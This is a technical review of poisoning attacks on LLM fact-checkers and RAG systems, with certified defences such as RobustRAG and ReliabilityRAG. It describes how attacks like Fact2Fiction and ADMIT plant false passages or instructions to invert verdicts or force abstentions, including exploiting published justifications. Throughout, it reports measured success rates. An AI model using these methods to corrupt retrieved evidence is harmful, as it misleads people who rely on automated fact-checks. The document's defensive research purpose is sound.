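An automated fact-checker receives a claim, searches for evidence and returns one of a few labels. AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of real-world claims, has four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Earlier datasets usually had no label for conflicting evidence.

An attacker can damage a correct verdict in two ways, each with its own breakdown point. The attacker can invert the verdict, turning "supported" into "refuted" or the reverse, or push it to an abstention, which is either "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

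### How an agentic fact-checker works

The simplest design searches once, using the claim as the query, and asks a language model for a label. Agentic fact-checkers let the model decide what to look up. Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024), in *DEFAME*, describe a system that works in six steps:

1. The model plans searches for the information it lacks.
2. The system runs the searches. A web search returns the top three pages.
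3. The model summarises the useful findings in a running report and drops irrelevant results.
4. It reasons about the claim step by step from the report.
5. It chooses a label. If the label is "not enough information", the system returns to the first step, for up to three rounds.
6. It writes a short justification with links to the main evidence.

InFact, which won the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, splits a claim into sub-questions, searches for evidence on each one, and combines the answers into a verdict. One AVeriTeC claim is that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A sub-question might be where the letter was first published, and a search without poisoned results would find Scoopertino, a satirical website. A planted text that only repeats the claim wouldn't answer this question and probably wouldn't rank highly for it.

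More searching doesn't necessarily improve the verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, compared a single search with more elaborate strategies on 293 claims. When the evidence was easy to find, the elaborate strategies used two to nine times as many model calls with no consistent gain in accuracy. Agents may also search less when they find a false answer. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a research agent running on GPT-5.4 made 7.1 searches on average, but 4.5 when the collection contained a misleading claim.

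### Attacking the sub-questions

*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack, also called Fact2Fiction, on DEFAME, InFact and a simple system that searches only for the claim itself. The attack splits the claim into sub-questions, as an agentic fact-checker would, and plants false evidence for each.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini and retrieved five pieces of evidence per search. Each claim had its own collection, with 823 items on average. The attacker added false items equal to 1% to 8% of the collection's size, or about 8 to 66 items for an average collection. The tests covered only claims that the system had correctly labelled "supported" or "refuted" before the attack. The attack success rate counts verdicts that changed from one of these labels to the other, while the system fail rate counts every wrong verdict, including abstentions. All figures in the table are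 percentages.

| System | Items added | Context share | Attack success rate | System fail rate | PoisonedRAG's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 1 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 55.8 | 33.5 |
| DEFAME | 2 | 80.3 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 40.9 |
| DEFAME | 4 | 91.6 | 58.4 | 69.9 | 45.0 |
| DEFAME | 8 | 95.1 | 63.6 | 74.7 | 42.4 |
| InFact | 1 | 25.4 | 46.0 | 65.3 | 35.8 |
| InFact | 2 | 46.4 | 54.5 | 74.5 | 43.1 |
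| InFact | 4 | 67.7 | 56.6 | 77.7 | 42.3 |
| InFact | 8 | 82.7 | 59.9 | 77.0 | 45.3 |

Splitting the claim gave some protection against PoisonedRAG, which targets the claim as a whole. With 8% poisoned text added, PoisonedRAG inverted 57.4% of the simple system's verdicts but only 42.4% of DEFAME's and 45.3% of InFact's. Fact2Fiction removed most of that protection, inverting 65.7% of the simple system's verdicts, 63.6% of DEFAME's and 59.9% of InFact's. Planted instructions inverted only 13.9% of InFact's verdicts at the same 8%.

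Published justifications help an attacker because they reveal which findings decided the verdict. The attacker can contradict those findings and concentrate a limited budget of false items on the sub-questions that matter most. When He and colleagues spread the false items evenly over the sub-questions instead, the attack's success rate at the 1% budget fell from 46.0% to 33.6% on InFact and from 42.4% to 34.6% on DEFAME. At the 8% budget, the difference was only three or four percentage points. An operator could withhold justifications, but readers would then have no way to check the verdicts.

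The system fail rates probably include some errors that the attack didn't cause. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent a model the same 293 requests twice, with random sampling turned off and no attack, 20 verdicts changed. The systems in the Fact2Fiction tests had random sampling turned on. Because the tests began with claims that the systems had got right, random changes in their verdicts could only add errors.

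The attack's success also depends on the fact-checker's underlying model. When DEFAME ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, Fact2Fiction inverted only about 46% of verdicts at the 8% budget, even though planted items made up roughly 90% of the evidence. At the 1% budget, a clustering filter based on TrustRAG cut the success rate to 26.0% on DEFAME and 26.6% on InFact.

### One to five passages per claim

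Fact2Fiction's false passages often fill most of the context. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack in which much of the genuine evidence remains. Without ever querying the target system, the attacker finds genuine counter-evidence on the web and revises each false passage until it misleads a separate fact-checker that also reads some of that evidence.

The researchers planted up to five passages for each of 400 claims from four datasets. Five passages make up about 0.00009% of the 5.4 million in the Wikipedia collection that FEVER and Climate-FEVER share, 0.07% of HealthVer's collection and 0.10% of SciFact's. With five planted passages per claim, the attack inverted 86% of verdicts on average across 11 models when the fact-checker read five passages, and 75% when it read ten.

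The following table gives success rates for three of the models, in percent, averaged over the four datasets.

| Planted passages | GPT-4o, k = 5 | GPT-4o, k = 10 | Llama 3.3 70B, k = 5 | Llama 3.3 70B, k = 10 | o1-mini, k = 5 | o1-mini, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 38 | 50 | 53 | 47 | 48 |
| 2 | 56 | 54 | 65 | 67 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 64 | 61 | 68 | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| 4 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 | 59 | 62 |
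| 5 | 84 | 68 | 87 | 78 | 79 | 63 |

With one to four planted passages, doubling the context from five passages to ten halved the planted share but made almost no difference. This supports Su and colleagues' suspicion that the number of planted passages matters more than their share. The share made a clear difference only with five planted passages, which can fill a five-passage context but only half of a ten-passage one.

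When set to return ten passages (k = 10), the retriever returned nearly every planted passage. One planted passage therefore reversed 38% of GPT-4o's verdicts even though the other nine passages were genuine. The genuine evidence was in principle good enough, because the researchers chose claims that GPT-4o had verified correctly from five clean passages.

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge claims by reading each of ten passages separately, five of them planted, and then took a vote. However, voting raised the attack success rate by 21.3 percentage points on average. They suggest that genuine passages often yield "not enough information" when read alone, whereas planted passages always support a definite verdict. For example, five planted votes for "refuted" beat two genuine votes for "supported" and three abstentions. A model that reads the genuine passages together can combine their partial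 evidence.

The attack also worked with different search methods. When the attacker planted five passages per claim, an average of 92% of them reached the top five results across four retrievers. An agent that wrote its own search queries still gave the attacker's verdict for 88% to 94% of claims, but each search returned only five passages, so planted ones could fill the results.

The same false passage can fool one model and not another. A passage planted to support the claim that Tuvalu's sea level isn't rising cited a leaked ministry report of stable sea levels. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the report, while GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned it but followed the genuine evidence.

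### Contaminated training evidence

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, planted false evidence only in the collection used to train the classifier that weighs the evidence, and tested the classifier with clean evidence. Their results show how false evidence in training can damage the classifier, but not what share of poisoned context flips a verdict.

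A language model wrote five false sentences for every training claim, using one of three strategies:

- Supporting evidence makes a false claim look true, for instance by inventing confirmation from an authority.
- Refuting evidence makes a true claim look false, for instance by asserting that official records don't mention it.
- "Extremification" pushes a half-true claim towards fully true or fully false, for instance by presenting only one side.

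The false sentences made up 3.1% of the training evidence for RAWFC, which has three labels, and 7.4% for LIAR-RAW, which has six. The table gives results for the larger of two retrievers. F1 combines the share of a label's claims that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label.

| Sentences retrieved per claim | RAWFC: planted share | RAWFC: relative F1 loss | LIAR-RAW: planted share | LIAR-RAW: relative F1 loss |
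|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1% | 15.2% | 17.4% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 4.6% | 25.1% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 12.3% | 35.2% | 46.9% |

On LIAR-RAW, the loss grew with the share of planted text, but on RAWFC there was no clear relationship. Each result comes from one training run. The LIAR-RAW classifier was also weak without poisoning, with an F1 of at most 0.28.

The researchers' defence, GLAD, retrieves 20 sentences and discards the ten most suspicious, judged by how much their embeddings differ from those of the other retrieved sentences and how unusual their vocabulary is. GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, whereas discarding ten at random would remove about half. TrustRAG removed 54% to 72%, and another defence, RAGDefender, removed only 27% to 38%.

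On LIAR-RAW with the larger retriever, contamination cut F1 from 0.266 to 0.133, and GLAD raised it to 0.239, recovering about 80% of the loss. With the smaller retriever, GLAD recovered 73%. The losses on RAWFC were too small relative to the variation between runs to give a reliable recovery rate. GLAD did not measurably reduce performance on clean evidence. But the attacker in these tests didn't know about GLAD, and Qazi and colleagues point out that one who did could imitate the vocabulary of the genuine evidence.

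### The share at which half the verdicts invert

The results for Fact2Fiction and ADMIT allow a rough estimate of how much of the context must be poisoned to flip half of the targeted verdicts. The figures below are linear interpolations between the tested levels.

| Fact-checker | Attack | Estimated context share |
|---|---|---|
| Simple system, GPT-4o-mini | Fact2Fiction | 79% |
| DEFAME, GPT-4o-mini | Fact2Fiction | 77% |
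| InFact, GPT-4o-mini | Fact2Fiction | 35% |
| GPT-4o, ten passages | ADMIT | 18% |
| o1-mini, ten passages | ADMIT | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ten passages | ADMIT | 10% or less |

These figures are averages across claims and don't give the breakdown point of any individual claim. One planted passage in ten inverted Llama's verdict on 53% of claims, so the breakdown point for those claims is at most 1/10.

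The estimates also depend on how many passages the model reads. ADMIT's estimate for GPT-4o rises from 18% to 34% when the model reads five passages instead of ten, because it takes about the same number of planted passages to do the same harm.

InFact's figure may be low because it divides its evidence among sub-questions. Suppose a fact-checker asks ten sub-questions and retrieves five passages for each. Twelve planted passages would make up only 24% of all the evidence, but they could supply every passage for the two sub-questions that decide the verdict. The overall share of planted passages can therefore understate an attacker's control over the verdict.

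The two attacks' results may differ because ADMIT's passages could be longer, because the attacker had tested them against genuine counter-evidence, or because the claims and most of the models were different. Within the ADMIT experiment, where these conditions were the same for every attack, PoisonedRAG needed a context share of about 30% to invert half of GPT-4o's verdicts, so the wording of the passages explains at least part of the difference.

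Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, tested fact-checkers built on newer models. They gave the fact-checkers three documents per claim and replaced none, one, two or all three with poisoned ones. When GPT-5.4 judged the claim in a single step, it lost half of its correct verdicts to false content only after more than two of the three documents were poisoned. With a method called RAFTS, which first builds arguments for and against the claim, the same model's accuracy fell from 51.7% to 9.2% when one genuine-looking document had altered facts.

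The test used six labels, from "true" to "false" plus "uncertain", and many of the wrong answers were close to the right one, so the fall doesn't show how many verdicts were inverted. On a scale that gives partial credit for near misses, RAFTS fell only from 82.5 to 61.4.

False claims are easier to plant when a model has no firm view about them. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), models accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when five of ten passages were planted. The attack succeeded on 52% of the claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly both with and without evidence, but on 98% of the claims for which it had answered "not enough information" both times.

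### Does an abstaining label help?

A fact-checker that can abstain has, in principle, a safe response to contradictory evidence. An attacker who wants a false claim endorsed fails if the verdict is "conflicting evidence", but that verdict may be enough for an attacker who only wants a false post to stay online. Wu and colleagues count an induced abstention as a failed attack, while *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) treats it as a goal in its own right.

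A simple voting rule illustrates the effect on the breakdown point. Suppose ten passages each support or refute a claim, and the fact-checker gives a verdict only if at least t passages agree, where t is more than five. Otherwise it abstains. If all ten genuine passages refute the claim, an attacker must replace t of them to get "supported" but only 11 − t to force an abstention.

| Passages that must agree | Replacements needed to invert the verdict | Replacements needed to force an abstention |
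|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

As with RAR's rejection rule, a stricter rule protects against inversion but makes it easier for an attacker to force an abstention. The strictest version resembles a rule that Pavlíček and colleagues used to check verdicts. If the model judges that one passage supports the claim and another refutes it, the system accepts neither decisive verdict. One planted passage could then block the correct answer if the model judged that it opposed the genuine evidence.

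Even without an attacker, the full set of checks lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC by six percentage points, to 65.0%. Across three datasets, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite correct label. The model had received all the reference evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33, and the checks overruled its decisive verdict on the other 18.

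The models rarely abstained under attack. When Fact2Fiction enlarged the collection by 8% with poisoned text, DEFAME got 74.7% of verdicts wrong, and 85% of those errors reversed the correct verdict. When ADMIT planted five passages per claim, GPT-4o, which read five passages, gave the attacker's verdict on 81 of 100 FEVER claims and abstained on only ten.

Fact-checkers are poor at recognising when to abstain in ordinary use too. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either abstaining label. Competitions give developers little reason to improve this. Only 8% of the claims in the test set described in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) have an abstaining label.

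Models can also have trouble detecting that evidence is missing. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which researchers deleted parts of the evidence and asked models whether the rest was sufficient. The models detected a missing date most easily and a missing adverbial phrase least easily.

A fact-checker that abstains may still reach a verdict later. When DEFAME finds "not enough information", it searches again, and the new search could retrieve genuine evidence or planted documents that earlier searches missed.

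## RobustRAG: separate readings combined by vote

RobustRAG, the defence for which Xiang and colleagues developed their certificates, limits the influence of any one passage by having the model read the passages separately. It works in three steps:

1. It splits the k retrieved passages into groups of ω neighbours in the ranking. By default ω = 1, so each passage forms its own group.
2. The model answers the question once per group, without seeing the other groups. If a group contains nothing relevant, the model should answer "I don't know".
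3. A fixed rule combines the answers.

A planted instruction may still control the answer from its own group, but it can't affect the other answers, so in the vote it counts the same as a false claim.

### The certificate for a vote

For a task with a fixed list of labels, the rule is a majority vote. Suppose ω = 1 and the attacker injects k' passages, which leaves k − k' honest votes. Let a be the number of these votes for the leading label and b the number for the runner-up. The attacker does best by giving all k' planted votes to the runner-up, so the verdict is safe if

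a − b > k'.

An attacker who alters existing passages can turn votes for the leader into votes for the runner-up. As in the certificate for nearest-neighbour classifiers, each such change narrows the margin by two. If the margin among all k clean votes is M, the verdict is safe if

M > 2k'.

Suppose the ten separate verdicts on a forum post split 7–3 for "violation". Altering two votes produces a 5–5 tie, and altering three reverses the majority to 4–6. The item breaks at 20% if a tie counts as a failure, and at 30% if it doesn't.

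| Clean vote | Altered votes for a tie | Altered votes for a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 1 | 2 |
| 7–3 | 2 | 3 |
| 8–2 | 3 | 4 |
| 9–1 | 4 | 5 |
| 10–0 | 5 | 6 |

The certificate treats a tie as a failure. By that standard, only a unanimous vote has a breakdown point of 50%.

For injected passages, the result also depends on the ranking. If the three dissenting passages rank last, the first three injected passages displace them. After four injections, the honest votes are 6–0, which four planted votes can't overturn. A fifth injection produces a tie between five honest votes and five planted ones. If the dissenting passages rank first, two injected passages displace two supporting ones and produce a 5–5 tie. The same 7–3 vote can therefore break when anywhere from 20% to 50% of the passages are injected.

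### Larger groups

With groups of two, ten passages produce only five votes, and an attacker can alter passages in different groups. Two altered passages can reverse a clean vote of 4–1 to 2–3. Reversing a 5–0 vote takes three, so even a unanimous vote has a breakdown point of 30%, compared with 50% for single passages. The table assumes that altered passages keep their places in the ranking and that ties count as failures.

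| Passages per group | Votes | Breakdown point of a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 30% |
| 3 | 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% |

The last row is ordinary RAG.

Larger groups of passages give the model more evidence for each answer. In one test with Mistral 7B, clean accuracy was seven percentage points lower when the model read passages singly than with ordinary RAG. Reading them in groups of three removed that difference but lowered the certified accuracy.

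Injected passages complicate the certificate for larger groups because they change which honest passages the model reads together. With groups of two, one passage injected at the top of the ranking pushes every honest passage down a place, so the second shares a group with the third instead of the first. Xiang and colleagues therefore check every possible set of positions for the injected passages and use the worst result.

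### Combining answers in free text

A simple vote would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers, so Xiang and colleagues designed two other rules for questions without a fixed list of labels.

The first, keyword aggregation, extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer. It counts how many answers contain each keyword, so repeating a word within one answer has no effect. If n of the answers are something other than "I don't know", the system keeps the keywords that appear in at least

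μ = min(αn, β)

answers. For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3. The model then receives the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without the passages, and writes the final answer.

Suppose nine honest passages and one planted passage all produce answers, so the threshold μ is 2. A keyword found in two or more honest answers always survives, while one found in exactly one honest answer survives only if the planted answer repeats it. The attacker's false answer appears in no honest answer, so its count is one and it never survives.

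If four keywords each appear in exactly one honest answer, the attacker can choose any subset of them to keep, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible lists. The certification procedure runs the model on every list and takes the worst response. If there are more than 15 such keywords, the procedure stops without certifying a result.

The protection weakens when few passages produce answers. With five answers, μ is 1, so the attacker's keyword is kept even if no other answer contains it. The certificate is valid only if μ exceeds the number of planted answers, but the published pseudocode doesn't check this. Unless the actual code checks it, the certified accuracy reported for keyword aggregation may be too high on questions that few passages answer.

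The second rule, decoding aggregation, combines the groups at each token as the model writes. The model computes next-token probabilities separately from each group, and the system adds them up. If the top token's total exceeds the second-highest total by more than a threshold η, the system writes the top token. Otherwise, it writes the token the model would choose without any passages. The system ignores groups for which the model is almost certain to answer "I don't know".

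Probabilities can't exceed 1, so each planted passage adds at most 1 to a token's total. Let A and B be the two highest totals from the honest passages alone. The possible outcomes are as follows.

| Honest lead, A − B | Next token |
|---|---|
| Above η + k' | Always the top honest token |
| Above \|η − k'\|, up to η + k' | The top honest token or the no-passage token |
| Above 0, up to η − k' | Always the no-passage token |
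| Any other value | Possibly a token of the attacker's choice |

The certification follows both branches in the second case and fails in the last. For short answers, η is 0, so with one planted passage every token needs an honest lead of more than 1. For biographies, Xiang and colleagues also tried η = 4, which prevents one planted passage from ever introducing a token of its own but makes the model write more of the text from memory.

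### Certified accuracy and measured attacks

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions per question-answering dataset, with ten passages from Google Search. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy against one injected passage, both in percent.

| Model | RealtimeQA, multiple choice (vote) | RealtimeQA (keywords) | RealtimeQA (decoding) | NQ (keywords) | NQ (decoding) |
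|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81 / 71 | 71 / 38 | 62 / 37 | 61 / 26 | 62 / 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 78 / 69 | 64 / 34 | 61 / 31 | 56 / 31 | 53 / 36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 / 70 | 56 / 38 | – | 54 / 37 | – |

RobustRAG does much better on multiple-choice questions, which are the most relevant to classifiers and monitors, than on short-answer questions, where the attacker can also interfere with the keywords or tokens.

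Certified accuracy was lower against an attacker who can alter a passage. For Mistral, it fell from 71% to 59% on multiple choice. With keyword aggregation, it fell from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA and from 26% to 20% on NQ.

Certified accuracy also declined as the number of injected passages rose. On multiple choice, Mistral's certified accuracy was above 50% with three injected passages out of ten, so more than half of the questions had a breakdown point of at least 4/10. Its certified accuracy fell to zero with five injected passages.

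Xiang and colleagues also ran actual attacks in which one passage in ten was planted and repeated the malicious text ten times. The table gives attack success rates in percent, first without a defence and then with keyword aggregation.

| Model | Attack | RealtimeQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Instruction | 66 → 15 | 85 → 11 |
| Mistral 7B | False content | 80 → 15 | 37 → 12 |
| Llama 2 7B | Instruction | 97 → 12 | 93 → 10 |
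| Llama 2 7B | False content | 76 → 11 | 38 → 9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Instruction | 82 → 5 | 68 → 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | False content | 32 → 5 | 14 → 5 |

With the defence, both attacks succeeded about equally often, as expected if each planted passage has the same limited influence whatever it contains. Some of the remaining successes may not be due to the attack, since a model can give the attacker's wrong answer by mistake.

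Under either attack, Mistral with keyword aggregation answered 72% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, about the same as with no attack. Its certified accuracy was only 38%, so its accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between 38% and 72%.

RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. This is well below ten times as long because each prompt contains only one passage. Short answers took under two seconds in the RobustRAG tests, but Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured 26 to 27 seconds per question for keyword aggregation in *PRA-RAG*, so running time depends heavily on the setup.

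### Later tests

The original experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Later researchers tested keyword aggregation on other models, though none are current. The attacks below used false content, and the results are again in percent.

| Test | Model | Dataset | Attack success, no defence | With keyword aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, 20% of 8 passages planted | Mistral 7B | NQ | 46 | 9 |
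| | | MS MARCO | 18 | 12 |
| | | HotpotQA | 48 | 24 |
| | Vicuna 7B | NQ | 45 | 8 |
| | | MS MARCO | 33 | 7 |
| | | HotpotQA | 43 | 10 |
| Dahal and Xiong, 1 of 5 passages planted | Llama 3 8B | NQ | 42 | 20 |
| | | HotpotQA | 35 | 34 |

Dahal and Xiong found much less protection. They adapted the published code to their own system and didn't reproduce the original exactly, but the smaller context may also explain part of the difference. With the default thresholds, five answers give μ = 1, so the filter keeps every keyword, including the attacker's. The final model must then choose between the true and false answers without being given the number of passages that supported each.

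In tests by Tan and colleagues, the defence raised Mistral's clean accuracy on NQ from 61% to 67% but lowered Vicuna's from 67% to 48%.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, tested a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, with ten passages. A planted instruction in the top-ranked passage cut the undefended system's accuracy on RealtimeQA from 77% to 49%. With keyword aggregation, accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%. The defence was less suitable for long texts, lowering the average score for biographies from 81 to 61 out of 100 even without an attack. The researchers attribute this drop to information lost in reducing each answer to keywords. Three of the researchers had also worked on RobustRAG.

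### How many passages help

A vote can protect an item only if enough honest passages take part. Suppose u useful passages all vote for the correct label, the other honest passages abstain, and the attacker adds k' votes for another label. If the injected passages displace only abstaining ones, the correct label wins if the useful honest passages outnumber the malicious ones (u > k'). If the attacker alters useful passages instead, the requirement rises to u > 2k'.

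In practice, u may be small. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, 26% of the documents Google Search returned for RealtimeQA contained the correct answer word for word, compared with 31% for NQ and 19% for TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Other documents may have given the answer in different words. But at those rates, ten passages would include only two or three useful ones, and three planted passages could often match or outnumber them.

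To study larger attacks, the researchers replaced the unhelpful documents with rephrased copies of helpful ones. Even so, Mistral with keyword aggregation answered only about 26% of RealtimeQA questions correctly when four of the ten passages contained planted instructions. An attacker with four coordinated passages can get a false keyword past a threshold of two or three, even if the other six passages all support the correct answer.

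A shortage of useful votes may also be why voting made GPT-4o's fact-checking worse in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

### What an operator can infer from the votes

The certificates assume that the evaluator knows which passages are clean and which answer is correct. The operator of a live system knows neither and sees only the votes, some of which may come from planted passages.

The operator can still draw a conclusion by assuming a limit k' on the number of planted passages. Each planted passage changes the margin by at most two, so if the observed margin exceeds 2k', the clean passages would have produced the same verdict. If the vote is 7–3, one planted passage could not have flipped the verdict, but two might have turned a 5–5 tie into 7–3.

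If the observed margin exceeds only k', the operator can still infer that the honest passages in the context favour the verdict, because the winning side would stay ahead after losing k' votes. With a 7–3 vote and three planted passages, for instance, the honest vote is at worst 4–3 for the winner. But the passages that the attacker displaced might have reversed the verdict.

Neither inference shows that the verdict is correct, since passages that weren't planted can also be wrong. The votes also can't confirm that the number of planted passages is within the assumed limit, because the vote may be 10–0 even when all ten passages are planted.

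An operator might accept a verdict only when the margin exceeds 2k' and send the rest to a human reviewer. An attacker could then try to force reviews. With k' = 1, altering one vote turns a clean 7–3 into 6–4, and the margin of two sends the verdict to review. To rule out both a flip and a forced review, the clean margin must exceed 4k'. With ten votes, that requires at least 8–2 to withstand one altered passage and a unanimous vote to withstand two.

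### Evidence spread over several passages

Separate reading fails when no single group contains enough evidence to answer the question. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. One passage names the director, and another gives the director's birthplace without mentioning the film. Neither passage is enough alone, so the model should answer "I don't know" for each. If an attacker plants a passage that gives a false birthplace for "the film's director", the model's answer from that passage is the only vote.

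Groups of two help only if both passages fall into the same group. If the system paired ten passages at random, the chance would be one in nine. Even then, the correct answer would have only one vote, which one planted passage could match. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *RAGSentinel* that isolation discards the consensus across documents.

Results on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, are mixed. Dahal and Xiong found almost no protection. But when Tan and colleagues tested Mistral without an attack, its accuracy was 57% with keyword aggregation and 55% without it. The model could evidently answer many questions from single passages or from memory.

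Isolation can also stop attacks that depend on combining passages. Dahal and Xiong tested planted passages meant to produce the false answer only when read with an honest passage. Of 311 attempts, seven worked strictly in this way, and keyword aggregation stopped six of them. But the number of responses containing the attacker's answer fell only from 27 to 25, because the defence introduced that answer in 11 other responses.

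Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. In the example, the system would first ask who directed the film and then where that person was born. An attacker would need to change only one of the two answers, so the final answer would be no more robust than the weaker of the two.

### The same method for training data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) had already used separate groups and a vote to protect classifiers against poisoned training data. The method splits a training set into disjoint parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. Inserting or deleting one training example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. The method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, and against nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs.

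Choosing the group size involves a similar tradeoff in both settings. Splitting the training data into smaller parts gives more votes, but each classifier learns from less data. *Finite Aggregation*, a later method from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), eases this problem by using each example to train several classifiers in a structured way. An inserted example then affects several votes, but there are also more votes in total.

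*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on every such defence. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular item correctly, the conjectured limit is Θ(N/n) poisoned examples in a training set of N. The Θ means that the limit grows in proportion to N/n, with an unspecified constant.

Partition aggregation comes close to this limit. It splits the N training examples into parts of n and trains one classifier on each, which gives N/n classifiers. If they all vote the same way, an attacker has to change about half of the votes, or N/(2n), to change the result. If the conjecture is true, no other defence can do better by more than a constant factor.

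The conjecture concerns training data, but the same reasoning suggests how group size limits RobustRAG. If one passage is enough to answer a question, ten passages allow ten votes and a breakdown point of up to 50%. If the answer requires two passages, ten passages can form only five informative groups, and the limit is 30%. Unhelpful passages also raise n, the number of passages needed. When 26% of the passages are useful, a reader needs about four on average to find a useful one. Dividing ten by four gives 2.5, close to the two or three planted passages that can match the number of useful ones among ten.

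According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), researchers have proved the conjecture only for certain simple learning problems. The paper also notes that the conjecture concerns attacks on one chosen item and can overstate the damage an attacker can do to many items at once. Poison that changes the result for one item may not affect another. The same caution applies to retrieved passages, since documents planted for one forum post may never reach the context for the next.

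## ReliabilityRAG: keeping the largest set of passages that agree

In RobustRAG, only labels, keywords or token probabilities reach the final step, so the answer can't draw on the full text of the passages. Shen and colleagues designed ReliabilityRAG to avoid this loss. The model again answers from each passage separately, but the system uses those answers only to decide which passages to trust. The model then reads the full text of the trusted passages together.

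### The contradiction graph

The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the question from each of the k passages alone. The system drops any passage that yields "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers. It is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or does neither.
3. The system draws a graph with a point for each passage. It joins two passages with a line if the NLI model gives "contradiction" a probability of at least 0.5.
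4. It finds the largest set of passages with no line between any two of them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
5. The model answers from the passages in that set.

In the paper's example, two of five passages are planted. Passages 1 and 2 don't contradict each other. Passages 3 and 5 are compatible with both but contradict each other, and passage 4 contradicts at least one of the first two. The largest contradiction-free sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. Since passage 3 ranks above passage 5, the model answers from passages 1, 2 and 3. If passage 5 is planted, this tie-break excludes it, but the same rule would have admitted the planted passage if it had ranked third and the honest one fifth.

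If the answers are labels, two of them contradict each other exactly when they differ, so the system doesn't need an NLI model to build the graph. The largest contradiction-free set is then all the passages whose answer is the most common label. If ten passages split 7–3 for "violation", the system keeps the seven. Up to this point the method is a majority vote with ties broken by rank.

The final reading then adds a risk, because a planted passage could lead the model to the majority label when read alone, then change the verdict once it joins the final prompt. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume a passage has the same effect whether the model reads it alone or with others. An operator who needs only a label could skip the final reading and return the label that the seven passages share.

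### One half with a perfect detector

If the NLI model never errs, the method keeps exactly the honest passages whenever fewer than half are planted. The k − k' honest passages don't contradict one another. A planted passage contradicts every honest one, so any contradiction-free set that includes it contains only planted passages and has at most k' members, which is fewer than k − k'. If exactly half the passages are planted, the two sets are the same size, and the method keeps the one that contains the rank 1 passage.

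This result assumes that all honest passages are relevant and agree with each other, so k should count only the passages that give an answer, as with voting.

### One fifth with an imperfect detector

For a detector that makes mistakes, Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result. Let m = k − k' be the number of honest passages. Let ε₁ be the chance that the detector sees a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a planted one. The theorem requires

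k' ≤ k/5, ε₁ < μ/m, and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)·e·m),

where e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and 1/2, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. If k is large enough, the chance that the chosen set contains a planted passage then shrinks exponentially as k grows. The proof assumes that errors on different pairs are independent.

With ten passages and two planted, m is 8. The table gives the error rates the theorem allows when δ is close to zero, its most generous value.

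| μ | False contradictions (ε₁) | Missed contradictions (ε₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 1.3% | below 28.5% |
| 0.25 | below 3.1% | below 23.0% |
| 0.4 | below 5.0% | below 17.5% |
| close to 0.5 | below 6.3% | below 13.8% |

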